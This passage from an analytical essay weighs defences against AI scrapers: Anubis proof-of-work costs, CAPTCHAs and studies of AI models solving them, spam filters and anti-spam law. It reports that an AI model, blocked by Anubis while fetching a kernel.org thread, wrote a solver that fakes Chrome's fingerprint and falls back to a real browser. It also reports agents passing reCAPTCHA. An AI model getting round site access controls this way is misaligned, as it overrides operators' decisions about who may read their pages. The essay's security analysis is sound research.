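Iaso limited the puzzle to browser-like visitors so as not to break feed readers and other legitimate automated tools. A bot that poses as Chrome has to solve the puzzle, while one that gives its own name skips it, but a site can then block that bot by name or limit its rate.

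### Six minutes for every site

Ormandy, a security researcher, came across Anubis when it blocked a text-based tool from reading kernel.org, and calculated what the puzzles would cost a scraper. The project had 11,508 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and Ormandy treated each star as one protected website. The calculation is:

11,508 sites × 2^16 tries ÷ 2^21 tries a second ≈ 360 seconds

Six minutes on one core of a free Google server would therefore be enough for a week's access to every site. At 2 cents an hour, that time would cost a fifth of a cent. Ormandy added that the cost would stay under a cent a month until several million sites used Anubis. That is true only on the free server, because at 2 cents an hour, one cent a month covers about 13,000 sites. The higher cost would still matter little to a company with a monthly cloud budget in the tens of millions of dollars.

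Ormandy also wrote a short C program that solved a real kernel.org puzzle in 0.017 seconds. While testing the program, Ormandy found that Anubis would issue a second token for the same solution the next day. The project fixed this within minutes of the report.

### One token per address

The estimate assumes that a scraper needs one token per site. NobodyNada, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objected that scrapers change IP addresses to get around rate limits, and that each new address needs a new token. On this view, the puzzle reinforces the ordinary rate limit, because a scraper must either keep one address and run into that limit or use thousands and solve a puzzle for each.

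In the same discussion, Symbiote reported receiving more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses in one day. NobodyNada recalculated the cost using that number of addresses. Half a million tokens would take 4.3 hours of processor time and cost about 10 cents, or about $1,000 for all 11,508 sites. If each token took a server a full second, the cost would be $2 to $3 per site and around $30,000 in total. NobodyNada was still somewhat sceptical of Anubis because AI companies have so much money, but thought the cost might persuade some operators to respect rate limits instead of evading them.

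A scraper pays the most if it solves a new puzzle for every page. Another commenter, uqers, argued that most scrapers don't keep their tokens, so they would have to do this. The table below shows the cost for LWN's archive of about 750,000 items, using Zakaria's browser speed, Ormandy's server speed and a price of 2 cents an hour.

| Anubis difficulty | Average tries | Search time in a reader's browser | Cost of 750,000 solutions |
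|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | $0.13 |
| 5 | about 1 million | 2 seconds | $2 |
| 6 | about 17 million | 34 seconds | $33 |
| 7 | about 268 million | 9 minutes | $533 |

In practice, readers wait longer than this because the puzzle page and then the real page also have to load. Zakaria puts the total delay at one to five seconds for difficulty 4.

The hypothetical operator from the earlier example, who spends 0.02 cents to fetch a page worth 0.1 cents, would make a profit of $600 on the archive. The operator would still make a profit at difficulty 7, which would make every reader wait nine minutes. Software written for speed would cut the operator's costs much further. Zakaria estimates that an ordinary compiled program makes about 50 million tries a second, a hundred times as many as a browser.

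An operator who runs the computation on other people's machines doesn't pay for it. Corbet raised this objection to proof of work, and NobodyNada conceded it. Laurie and Clayton's second calculation covered the same situation for spam, but proof of work is even weaker against scraping. A spammer needed each hijacked machine to send far more email than its owner would, which left at least a small gap in which to set a limit. A scraper with more addresses than pages needs each machine to fetch only one page, so each machine does no more work than a single reader's.

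It isn't clear how many scrapers work this way. When Ryabitsev joked that a difficulty-6 puzzle might set a proxy television on fire, other administrators replied that the household devices probably only pass traffic along while the operator solves the puzzles elsewhere. Ryabitsev accepted that this was possible. In that case the operator does bear the computing cost, but the table shows that it is small.

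### Crawlers that solve and crawlers that give up

The mathematics of proof of work prevents scrapers from skipping the computation, but nothing stops them from doing it. In April 2025 a commenter in the discussion *anubis works* relied on the first point when writing that the mechanism was "not really subject to an arms race".

Codeberg, a code-hosting community based in Berlin, announced in August 2025 that AI crawlers were severely slowing its site. According to the announcement, which was shared on the forum site Lemmy, the crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that some of the bots came from networks operated by Huawei. If those bots ran on rented servers, somebody was willing to pay for the computation.

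At kernel.org, Ryabitsev reported evidence that bots were solving challenges at difficulty 5, and said that at difficulty 6 only extremely patient people could use the site. The administrators had no setting left that would deter the bots and that readers would tolerate, much as Laurie and Clayton had predicted for email.

By July 2026, a scraper's operator could have an AI model write the solver. Zakaria, a programmer working on a change to the Linux kernel, asked a model to read a mailing-list discussion on kernel.org, and Anubis blocked it. The model then wrote a tool that solves the puzzle, copies Chrome's connection fingerprint and opens a real browser if those methods fail. Zakaria concluded that Anubis works as a "regressive tax", because a scraper can reuse its token while people wait on every fresh visit. If visitors solve ten million puzzles a day, which is a guess, and each takes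 two seconds, they lose about 230 years of human time each year.

Zakaria's test is weaker evidence about mass scraping than the post suggests, because one person's AI model fetching a discussion from one address makes about as many requests as a human reader, whom Anubis would also admit. The test does show that writing a solver now takes almost no effort.

In the podcast interview, Iaso admitted to having once thought that Anubis's proof of work itself provided security, but now believes that any barrier causes low-effort scrapers to get "very confused and give up". Most of them never run JavaScript, so they can't get past the puzzle page. Some use a real browser without a visible window, but they don't save cookies, so they have to solve a new puzzle for every page.

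A flood of requests in August 2026 supports this. The code server for the social-network software Friendica issued at least 141,090 puzzles to 136,393 different addresses in about four hours, according to utzer (2026), who helps run it. At difficulty 4, solving them all would have cost under 3 cents. Yet in a short sample, a client posing as an old Android phone solved none of its 11 puzzles, and one calling itself a crawler solved none of its 12. These bots evidently left the puzzles unsolved because nobody had programmed them to attempt them, not because of the price. The sample is tiny, though, and utzer was also using a rate limit, so the server's responsiveness can't be credited to Anubis alone.

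Techaro, the name under which Iaso publishes Anubis, has acted on the same view. In its example settings, Anubis assigns points for suspicious traits and gives an ordinary browser a puzzle of difficulty 2, which takes 256 tries on average. A scraper could solve one such puzzle for every item in LWN's archive in about a minute and a half of server time. Less suspicious visitors get a check with no proof of work. With settings like these, Anubis mainly tests whether a visitor behaves like a browser, and the computation is almost incidental.

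### The memory-hard puzzles of September 2026

Iaso hasn't given up on proof of work entirely. In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (2026), Iaso announced that the next version would let administrators replace SHA-256 with argon2id, a memory-hard function. Each try has to fill and read a sizeable block of memory, so a graphics card, which gets its speed by running many tries at once, soon runs out. Iaso expects this to stop people from asking AI models to write graphics-card solvers. The new code also runs in WebAssembly, a format that browsers execute faster than ordinary JavaScript, which should narrow the speed gap between a reader's browser and a scraper's compiled program. Some people switch WebAssembly off, and in *I hate compilers* (2026) Iaso worried about locking them out.

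Memory-hard puzzles can reduce the scraper's advantage in speed, but the time readers are willing to wait still limits how much a puzzle can cost the scraper. Suppose the new function removed the advantage, so that a server core worked no faster than a core in a reader's laptop. A puzzle that kept four laptop cores busy for two seconds would then take a scraper eight seconds on one server core, at a cost of about 0.004 cents. For the invented operator with a profit of 0.08 cents a page, the reader's wait would have to be about 36 seconds before scraping became unprofitable, even if the scraper solved a puzzle for every page. With tokens that last a week, a scraper can also use each solution for as many pages as the site's rate limit allows.

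### How long the puzzle holds

Proof of work has not kept scrapers out permanently and is unlikely to, because an operator who values the pages can afford to solve any puzzle that readers will tolerate.

Proof of work can keep the load tolerable for some sites as long as most of their unwanted visitors are crude bots. Friendica's server seems to be in that position. Sending a puzzle takes the server far less work than building a page from a database, so bots that don't solve it can keep sending requests without doing much harm. This protection depends on the bots' operators not adapting, so it can disappear quickly, as it did at Codeberg.

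Proof of work best fits the third meaning of "outlast" because it gains a site time, as it did at kernel.org for a few months per setting. How much time depends mostly on how long bot operators take to add a solver. A solver written for one Anubis site works on the others, so operators gain more from writing one as more sites install Anubis, and an AI model can now write it for them.

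## CAPTCHAs: tests that machines learned to pass

A scraper can always solve a proof-of-work puzzle because it takes only computation. A CAPTCHA asks the visitor to do something that people find easy and computers find hard, such as reading a distorted word or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". More than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb's *Robot Visions* (2026).

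### A test built on an unsolved problem

In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined the idea formally with three numbers. At least a share α of people must each pass the test with a probability above β. Any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve a hard AI problem. A problem is hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult.

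That makes the defence temporary by design. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. They accepted this partly because breaking a CAPTCHA would mean an advance in AI, which they called a "win-win" situation. They also noted that a CAPTCHA only has to be too hard when the visitor answers it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. Once a program could solve one kind of problem, a site would switch to another, and the program could not reverse earlier refusals.

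The second argument suits email sign-ups better than scraping. A bot that failed to open an account in 2003 gained nothing when later software could pass the test, but an article that a scraper failed to copy is usually still online when better software arrives. Von Ahn and colleagues did consider scraping. They noted that a site could add a tag asking search engines' bots to stay away, but would need a CAPTCHA to guarantee that they did.

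A CAPTCHA can work even if people pass only slightly more often than programs, because a site can repeat the test. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chance to 1%. People also make mistakes, so the site has to use enough puzzles to tell the two groups apart. That number grows with the inverse square of the gap between their pass rates, β − η, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the puzzles needed. If programs do better than people, repeating the test doesn't help.

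### From distorted words to photographs

The first well-known break came the same year. Yahoo was using a CAPTCHA called EZ-Gimpy, which showed one distorted word on a cluttered background, to stop bots from opening thousands of free email accounts a minute. Mori and Malik's *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* described a program that compared shapes in the image with the shapes of known words. It identified 176 of 191 words (92%). A harder version, Gimpy, asked for any three of ten words overlaid in pairs. The program passed only 33% of 24 tests, but Mori and Malik considered Gimpy broken too, because a computer can try thousands of times.

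Blum was delighted with the result, according to *Up to the Challenge*, an article in SIAM News. Speaking as an academic, Udi Manber of Yahoo also welcomed it, but he added that "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done." Yahoo introduced a new design in August 2004.

About a decade later, researchers tested a neural network on the hardest distorted text in Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used CAPTCHA service, and it read 99.8% of the puzzles correctly. They had built the network to read house numbers in street photographs for making maps. Scraper operators therefore don't have to pay for the research that breaks a CAPTCHA, since other people work on the same problems for their own reasons.

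reCAPTCHA moved on to photographs. In its second version, the visitor ticks a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google's system estimates how trustworthy the visitor is from the browser, its cookies and its history. A trusted visitor passes at once. Anyone else sees either nine separate photographs or one photograph cut into 16 squares, and has to select those that contain, say, a fire hydrant. The third version normally shows the visitor nothing. It gives the website a score between 0 and 1, and the site decides what to do with low scorers, often by giving them the older photograph puzzle.

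In 2016 Sivakorn and colleagues solved 70.78% of the photograph puzzles automatically. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) describes a bot that passed the test in all 100 runs. It needed 2.7 puzzles on average, while the one human tester needed 3.5 under the same conditions, but the difference could be due to chance.

Plesner and colleagues also found that the visitor's reputation was a bigger obstacle to the bot than the photographs. When the bot used the cookies and history of a real person's browser, the average number of puzzles fell from 8.4 to 2.7. When it made all its attempts from one IP address, it passed about 20 times, and then reCAPTCHA kept giving it puzzles until the researchers stopped the run at about 200. Changing addresses avoided this, so a defence based on reputation has the same weakness against residential proxies as any other filter based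 on addresses.

In their original definition of a CAPTCHA, von Ahn and colleagues insisted that its code be public and that its security not rest on a secret database, so that beating it would require progress in AI. Google's scoring depends on private data about visitors, so by that definition it isn't a CAPTCHA.

By 2023 people had lost their advantage on most tests in use. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) found that bots were right 85% to 100% of the time, mostly above 96%, while people were right 50% to 85% of the time. Bots were faster on every type except reCAPTCHA's photographs, where the times were nearly equal, at 17.5 seconds for bots and 18 for people. The human accuracy figures are approximate, because the study scored people's readings of distorted text by how often participants agreed with one another. Repeating a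 test now favours bots. If people pass 85% of the time and bots pass 96%, a site that asks for ten correct answers in a row admits 20% of the people and 66% of the bots.

### General-purpose AI and the puzzles of 2025 and 2026

The bots in those studies mostly relied on software trained for one kind of puzzle, so a site could hope to stop them by changing the puzzle. That defence is weaker against general AI models, which can follow the instructions for a puzzle they have never seen.

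In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested AI agents that operate a web browser on 20 types of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every agent still scored far lower. By February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models solved one such puzzle, which involves selecting an animal, every time, and another, in which the visitor swaps two squares to complete a bingo row, 80% to 90% of the time.

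Two studies from September 2026 tested the photograph version of reCAPTCHA. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop and passed 463 of 500 live sessions (92.6%) on demonstration pages and real login pages. In an offline test that counted only exact answers, the models solved 58% of the nine-photograph puzzles and 43.5% of the 16-square puzzles. They did much better on live sites because reCAPTCHA accepts near misses and offers another puzzle after a failure. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds.

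Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave puzzles to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with written instructions and no special code. It solved 95.5% of the nine-photograph puzzles, taking 38 seconds on average, and 50.5% of the 16-square ones, taking 84 seconds. It was often too slow for live sessions, which expire after about two minutes, but this time limit is weak protection because models keep getting faster.

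Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, passed all 100 of their live sessions, though only on Google's demonstration page. Their system uses a small, fast image classifier and sends doubtful images to a larger, slower model. They then simulated an arms race over 12 monthly rounds. Each month the CAPTCHA's operator altered the pixels of its images to fool the small classifier, sometimes cutting its accuracy on those images almost to zero. The larger model could still read most of them, and the researchers used its answers to retrain the small classifier, whose accuracy then returned to between 60% and 64% on average.

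The result supports the claim that defenders must do more work in every round, but the simulated operator was at a disadvantage because it attacked only the small classifier and didn't know about the larger model that was repairing it. An operator that fooled both might do more lasting damage, if people could still recognise the pictures. The bot's side also had an advantage because nobody had to label images by hand.

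### Puzzles designed against AI agents

Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle because existing ones had failed. Some involve counting holes, mentally folding a box or recognising a shape that is visible only when it moves. A program generates most of the puzzles together with their answers, so a site can have as many as it needs. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, while the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

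The gap exists partly because they kept a puzzle design only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a small trial set and people solved more than 90%. This selects designs that are hard for the models available at the time, and newer models have since replaced those. Von Ahn and colleagues proposed the same method, which is to find a new problem whenever machines solve the old one. It works only if designers find problems faster than AI developers solve them, and the puzzles that agents failed in May 2025 lasted less than a year.

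Liu and colleagues also argue that attacking their puzzles would be ruinously expensive. In their tests, GPT-5.2 cost $3,122 to run, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. But their figures for a cheaper model weaken the argument. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the 519 puzzles for $6.50, or about 40 cents per success. However, it failed about 30 times for every success, and a site could detect that pattern and block the visitor.

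Another approach is to check both the visitor's answer and how they solved the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on simulated CAPTCHAs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the plain puzzles and 62% of the harder versions. When the system also required a believable sequence of clicks and drags, Claude's score fell to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%.

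Those scores probably overstate how well CAPTCHAs work, because the models were general-purpose agents that had not been adapted to move a cursor convincingly. Plesner and colleagues' bot needed about half as many puzzles to pass when it moved the cursor across the screen instead of clicking directly on its targets. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Song and colleagues tested.

New designs protect only the sites that adopt them, and the most popular CAPTCHA has changed slowly. Bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars still made up more than three quarters of the puzzles that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected in 2026, ten years after the first successful attack on photo puzzles.

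### Paying people to solve them

A bot operator can also get past a CAPTCHA without AI by using a commercial service that forwards the puzzle to a worker, usually in a low-wage country, and returns the answer to the bot. A better puzzle can't prevent this, because a human solves it.

Motoyama and colleagues studied CAPTCHA-solving services in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). Answers usually came back within half a minute, and most were right. The cheapest service charged about $1 per thousand solutions, and some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand. At $1 per thousand solutions, solving one CAPTCHA per page costs $1 per thousand pages. If each solution opens 100 pages, the cost falls to one cent per thousand pages.

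The study judges CAPTCHAs by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the test protects. By this measure, a CAPTCHA that every bot can pass may still be worth having if passing it costs more than the bot's operator would gain.

### What a pass costs and what it opens

The invented operator from the earlier examples fetches pages worth 0.1 cents each at a cost of 0.02 cents each, which leaves 80 cents per thousand pages to spend on CAPTCHAs. The table shows how many pages each pass must open before that operator makes money. The figures include the cost of failed attempts but not of proxies.

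| Way past the test | Cost of 1,000 passes | Pages each pass must open |
|---|---|---|
| Human solvers at the 2010 price | $1 | 2 |
| Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free models, on a computer rented for an assumed 10 cents an hour | about $3 | 4 |
| Halligan, a 2025 solver that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o | about $40 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on nine-photograph puzzles | about $157 | 197 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on Liu and colleagues' new puzzles | about $390 | 490 |

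The Claude figure is based on solving one puzzle, although reCAPTCHA often requires several. Human solvers may charge more than they did in 2010, but even at three times the price, each pass would need to open only four pages.

A cent buys only ten human CAPTCHA solutions, compared with about 58,000 proof-of-work solutions at Anubis's default difficulty. In the flood from half a million addresses that Symbiote reported, Anubis tokens for every address would have cost the scraper about 10 cents, while human solvers would have charged about $500 for one CAPTCHA per address. The scraper fetched about two pages per address, so the CAPTCHAs would have cost 50 cents per thousand pages and cut the invented operator's profit from 80 cents to 30. A CAPTCHA on every page would have wiped out the profit.

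The cost of solving CAPTCHAs is the best argument for using them against AI scrapers. A tenth of a cent is negligible for a ticket bot that may make many dollars from one purchase. For a scraper that wants millions of pages worth a fraction of a cent each, that cost is significant on every page, so many scrapers would probably not even try. The crude bots that give up on Anubis's puzzle page would presumably give up on a CAPTCHA too, although none of these studies measured how many AI scrapers solve CAPTCHAs in practice.

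A site can't ask for a CAPTCHA on every page. Someone opening an email account solves one puzzle and may never see another, but someone reading ten articles would spend about three minutes on photo puzzles at the speed Searles and colleagues measured. Complaints about the test are already common, and *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concluded that sites should abandon reCAPTCHA's second version. In practice, a site has to let each pass cover many pages, so a scraper that keeps its IP address and stays below the rate limit needs very little effort per page.

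A site that wants to appear in search results also has to exempt search engines' crawlers from CAPTCHAs. Chatbots that draw on those search engines can then use its pages without anyone solving one.

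## Email spam: what filters did and what anti-spam laws did

Engineers proposed proof of work for email, and Yahoo used CAPTCHAs to protect email accounts, long before anyone tried either against AI scrapers. Filtering did far more than either to keep spam out of inboxes. The recipient's email provider checks each message and sets aside those that look like spam. The United States has also regulated spam nationally since January 2004.

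### How filters recognise spam

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) popularised a filter that adapts to each user's email. Graham, a programmer, argued that spammers can get past any other barrier but always have to deliver a sales pitch, so software that recognises the pitch will catch them.

The filter starts with two collections, one of spam and one of legitimate email, and gives each word a score:

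score = (b ÷ B) / (2g ÷ G + b ÷ B)

Here b and g are the number of times the word appears in spam and in legitimate email, and B and G are the number of emails in each collection. Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block legitimate email, which Graham considered a much worse mistake than letting spam in. Scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99. To judge a new email, the filter takes the 15 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

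P = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)

If P is above 0.9, the filter treats the email as spam.

Suppose "mortgage" appears 190 times in 4,000 spam emails and five times in 4,000 legitimate ones. If the filter counts legitimate uses double, the word's score is 190 ÷ (190 + 10), or 0.95. If "guarantee" also scores 0.95, an email in which only those two words stand out gets 0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.0025), or 0.997, and goes to the spam folder. If the recipient is a programmer and the email also mentions Lisp, a programming language that spammers never write about, "Lisp" scores 0.01. The combined score falls to 0.78, and the filter delivers the email.

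Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five in 1,000 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones. He tested it on his own email, using word scores also drawn from his own email. Simple rules did much worse. For example, searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate messages. The filter also adapts when spammers change their wording. If they misspell a word to get past a list of banned terms, the misspelling soon gets a higher spam score than the original, because nobody else writes it.

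A blocklist filters email by the sender's address rather than its content. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, publishes a free list of IP addresses that it has verified as sources of spam. Internet providers use the list to refuse email from those addresses, according to the US Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). Spammers responded by disguising the source of their email. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2008) describes senders who gave many false addresses and domain names so that their email seemed to come from many computers, and others who hijacked strangers' machines. Scraper operators now do much the same with residential proxies.

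Sender authentication makes it harder to forge the domain name in an email's "From" line. It has three parts:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of servers that may send its email, and the receiving provider checks the connecting IP address against the list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server signs each email, and the provider checks the signature against a key that the domain publishes, as in Web Bot Auth.
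- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the domain owner publishes instructions for email that passes neither check for the domain in the "From" line. The provider can deliver it, treat it as suspicious or refuse it.

A spammer can register a new domain and pass all three checks, much as a badly behaved scraper could sign its requests. Authentication is useful because it gives a provider a reliable name to link to a good or bad reputation. Some criminals exploit the good reputation of other organisations. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes malicious emails that carried the domains of real industrial companies and went out through a reputable cloud provider, so their technical details looked authentic.

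### How much spam arrives

Kaspersky, a security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam. *CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2009) cites estimates of 45% for 2003 and 97% for 2009. These figures come from organisations using different methods, so the trend is only approximate, but spammers kept sending spam through two decades of filtering.

Most spam never reaches an inbox. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users. Taken literally, these numbers mean that at most 14 million spam emails a day get through, or about one per user every six months. Few Gmail users get so little spam, so Google's figures probably leave out a lot of email that they would call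 spam.

Independent tests also report very high catch rates. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) published results for ten full email security products and one open-source filter. One of them, Bitdefender's GravityZone Premium, caught 99.982% of spam without blocking any legitimate email, according to Virus Bulletin (2026), the company that runs the tests. Half of the products it tested took part privately, so the published scores may overstate the industry's performance. Virus Bulletin also warned in its *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) that a product's catch rate in the test is not the rate its customers will see.

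### Why filtering held, and whether scraping is similar

A puzzle such as Hashcash was meant to raise C, the cost of each email, in the inequality V > C + pF. Filters reduce V, because people don't buy from emails they never see. If a filter stops 99.9% of a spammer's email, the spammer must send 1,000 times as much to make the same sales.

Graham predicted that good filters would make spam unprofitable and that spammers would "actually stop sending it". Instead, they sent more, because hijacked computers made extra emails almost free. Virginia's petition cites a spam operation that made one sale for every 12 million emails and still netted $7,000 to $9,000 a day.

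Filters could keep inboxes usable despite this growth for several reasons, and scraping shares them only in part.

**Large providers see the same spam many times.** A campaign hits thousands of Gmail accounts, some recipients report it, and Google can then block the remaining copies. In 2024 a new language model helped Gmail block 20% more spam and review 1,000 times as many user reports each day, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024). Cloudflare and Akamai see a similarly wide range of web traffic, but they get much less help from the public. Anyone can recognise spam after opening it, but a website's owner often can't tell whether a request came from a scraper, even afterwards. Decoy links identify some scrapers with certainty, mostly cruder bots.

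**An email provider can examine a whole message, including the sales pitch, before delivering it.** A minute's delay rarely matters. A request for a web page contains no pitch, so Graham's main argument for filtering, which relies on the pitch, doesn't apply. The site also has to respond while the visitor waits, and the best evidence of a bot, such as reading pages in alphabetical order, appears only after the site has served some of them. Mistakes are harder to correct on the web too, because a wrongly blocked reader sees an error and may not come back, whereas an email blocked by mistake is still in the spam folder.

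A spam filter protects the same people it inconveniences. Gmail users tolerate an occasional mistake because they would otherwise have to delete the spam themselves. A website's defences against scraping bots protect the site, but its readers have to put up with the delays and puzzles. The site also can't see what happens to a page after serving it. If a chatbot answers from that page a year later, the publisher loses a reader without knowing which request was responsible.

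A spam email that slips through a filter wastes a few seconds of one person's time, and the spammer has to get past the filter again to reach the next person. A scraper that fetches one extra page does similarly little harm to a server. But it needs to copy an article only once for a chatbot to be able to use it in answers to all its users. Filters like those that protect inboxes are therefore much better at limiting server load than at keeping sites from losing visitors to chatbots.

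Bot filters nearly as accurate as email filters would still stop many scrapers. The hypothetical operator in the earlier examples pays 0.02 cents per attempt for pages worth 0.1 cents each. If a site refused more than four in five attempts, the operator would lose money, assuming a refused attempt costs as much as a successful one. It would be hard to reach that accuracy against scrapers that use real browsers on home connections without also turning away readers.

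### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

Before 2004, US email providers relied on state anti-spam statutes and on older law such as trespass, under which CompuServe sued a spammer. The federal CAN-SPAM Act (Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing), which took effect that year, lets businesses send unsolicited advertising by email if they avoid false sender details and misleading subject lines, identify the email as an advertisement, include a postal address, and offer a way to opt out of further messages.

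Recipients can't sue under the Act. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009), Congress gave the right to sue only to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), certain other federal and state agencies, state attorneys general, and internet access providers harmed by violations. A provider can claim up to $100 for each email with false sender details and up to $25 for most other violations, and a court can triple these amounts.

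In theory, the penalty was more than large enough to deter spammers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that a spammer earned 0.1 cents per email, so a 1 in 300,000 chance of paying $300 would wipe out that revenue. The law could fail only if victims almost never won such awards, or if spammers couldn't or didn't pay them.

Kigerl, a criminologist, tested the Act's effect using 2,071,965 spam emails that bait addresses received between February 1998 and December 2008. Software checked each email for features the law requires, and Kigerl looked for a break in the monthly figures at January 2004. He found no significant change in the volume of spam, the share that offered a way to unsubscribe, the share that gave a postal address, or the share that came from US addresses. The share whose subject line matched the content fell by about nine percentage points, from about 81% before the Act.

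Kigerl's test was too weak to rule out a modest effect. Kigerl estimated that spam volume fell, but the standard error was two and a half times the estimate, so the data also fit a substantial fall or rise. Honest subject lines began to decline around 2002, and the software's judgements of them agreed poorly with a person's. Spam was also growing quickly in those years, which Kigerl suggests may have hidden any benefit.

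Surveys of compliance gave worse results. Kigerl cites a study in which 14.3% of sampled spam followed the rules six months after the Act took effect and 5.7% did two years after. MX Logic, which sold spam filters, never found more than 7% compliance and found less than 1% throughout 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*. Neither set of figures covers the period before the Act, so they don't show whether spammers would have behaved worse without it.

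### Prosecutions, fines and prison

Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, compared monthly enforcement, as reported in the news, with 5.5 million spam emails from 1998 to 2013. More trials and more convictions in one month were followed by less spam in the next, but fines made no detectable difference. News reports of spammers going to jail were associated with more spam, while a higher total number of days in jail was associated with less. Kigerl's explanation is that short sentences embolden other spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

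He also suggests that many spammers earn enough to treat fines as a business expense. The spam operation described in Virginia's petition would have earned back a $1 million fine in about four months.

These results are suggestive at best. *Deterring Spammers*, the paper behind the article, tested 13 measures of enforcement. At the usual 5% threshold, 13 unrelated measures would have about an even chance of producing at least one false positive. Kigerl found several effects, so luck is less likely to explain them all, but monthly correlations can't show that the trials caused the falls. Prosecutors may also have been busiest when spam was declining for other reasons, such as the shutdown of networks of hijacked computers.

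Some spammers may have moved abroad instead of stopping. *Email spam origins* (2018) reports that more CAN-SPAM trials and more media attention predicted less spam linked to the United States, with the largest effect on US domain names. Recipients gain nothing if the same email arrives through a foreign domain. Enforcement against scrapers could have the same result if operators can move to countries where courts won't pursue them.

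### Consent laws in Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada are stricter and require consent before a business sends commercial email. Australia's Spam Act 2003, which took full effect in April 2004, lets businesses infer consent from an existing relationship. Senders must also identify themselves and offer a way to unsubscribe. Canada's law, in force since July 2014, is similar, and its regulator can fine a company up to C$10 million per violation. The law was also due to let individuals sue from July 2017, but the government suspended that provision before it took effect.

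Kigerl recommended a consent rule for the United States and expected legitimate marketers to obey it. Consent laws probably affect these companies most, because they are identifiable and have assets and customers to lose. The laws have much less effect on criminals abroad, and Kaspersky traced 32.5% of the world's spam in 2025 to Russia. Australia, Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on enforcement, but Kigerl thought three countries were too few to deter spammers worldwide. Consent rules for scraping would probably also affect identifiable operators more than anonymous ones.

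### Jaynes and the ban on disguise

Virginia made it a crime to forge sender information in unsolicited bulk email, and a felony to do so for more than 10,000 recipients in a day. According to the state's petition, Jeremy Jaynes sent more than 55,000 emails to customers of the internet provider AOL on three days in July 2003, under false domain registrations. He also had a stolen list of 107 million AOL addresses. A jury convicted him, and the judge accepted its recommendation of nine years in prison.

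The Virginia Supreme Court upheld the conviction in February 2008, agreed to rehear the case, and struck down the law that September. The statute covered all bulk email, including anonymous political and religious messages. Datamation quotes the court's reasoning that email requires a sender's IP address and domain name, so the only way to stay anonymous is to give false ones. Virginia replied that the court had struck down a useful law over political spam that might not exist. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2009, according to *Commonwealth v. Jaynes (amicus)*, a page by the ACLU of Virginia, which supported the challenge.

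The ruling matters for proposals such as the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would also penalise disguise. Journalists and researchers who scrape anonymously could argue that a broad ban penalises them along with commercial operators. They would have to persuade a court that the protection for anonymous speech covers a program that only reads. Legislators could reduce the risk of such a challenge by covering only commercial scraping, as CAN-SPAM covers only commercial email.

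### Gordon and the right to sue

James Gordon made a living from suing spammers. He ran a small email domain on rented server space and signed up to between 100 and 150 mailing lists. He then sued Virtumundo, an online marketing company, over about 13,800 emails that reached accounts on the domain. At one stage he asked for $10,257,000 for 7,890 of them, or $1,300 each.

In 2009 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Gordon had no right to sue. He was not a genuine internet access provider, since GoDaddy owned the server and Verizon supplied the connection. He had also suffered none of the harms Congress had in mind, such as crashes, slower networks or the cost of extra equipment and staff. The judges were troubled that he had avoided blocking spam in order to collect more of it. They also held, the law firm Proskauer (2009) notes, that federal law displaced the Washington State anti-spam statute under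 which he had sued. Goldman, in *An End to Spam Litigation Factories?*, thinks the judges mainly objected to Gordon's "transparent efforts to manufacture a claim".

Restricting who can sue discourages people from provoking violations for profit, but it leaves enforcement to bodies with little time or reason for it. Kigerl considers the FTC underfunded and notes that internet providers gain little by suing spammers because recipients bear most of the cost of spam.

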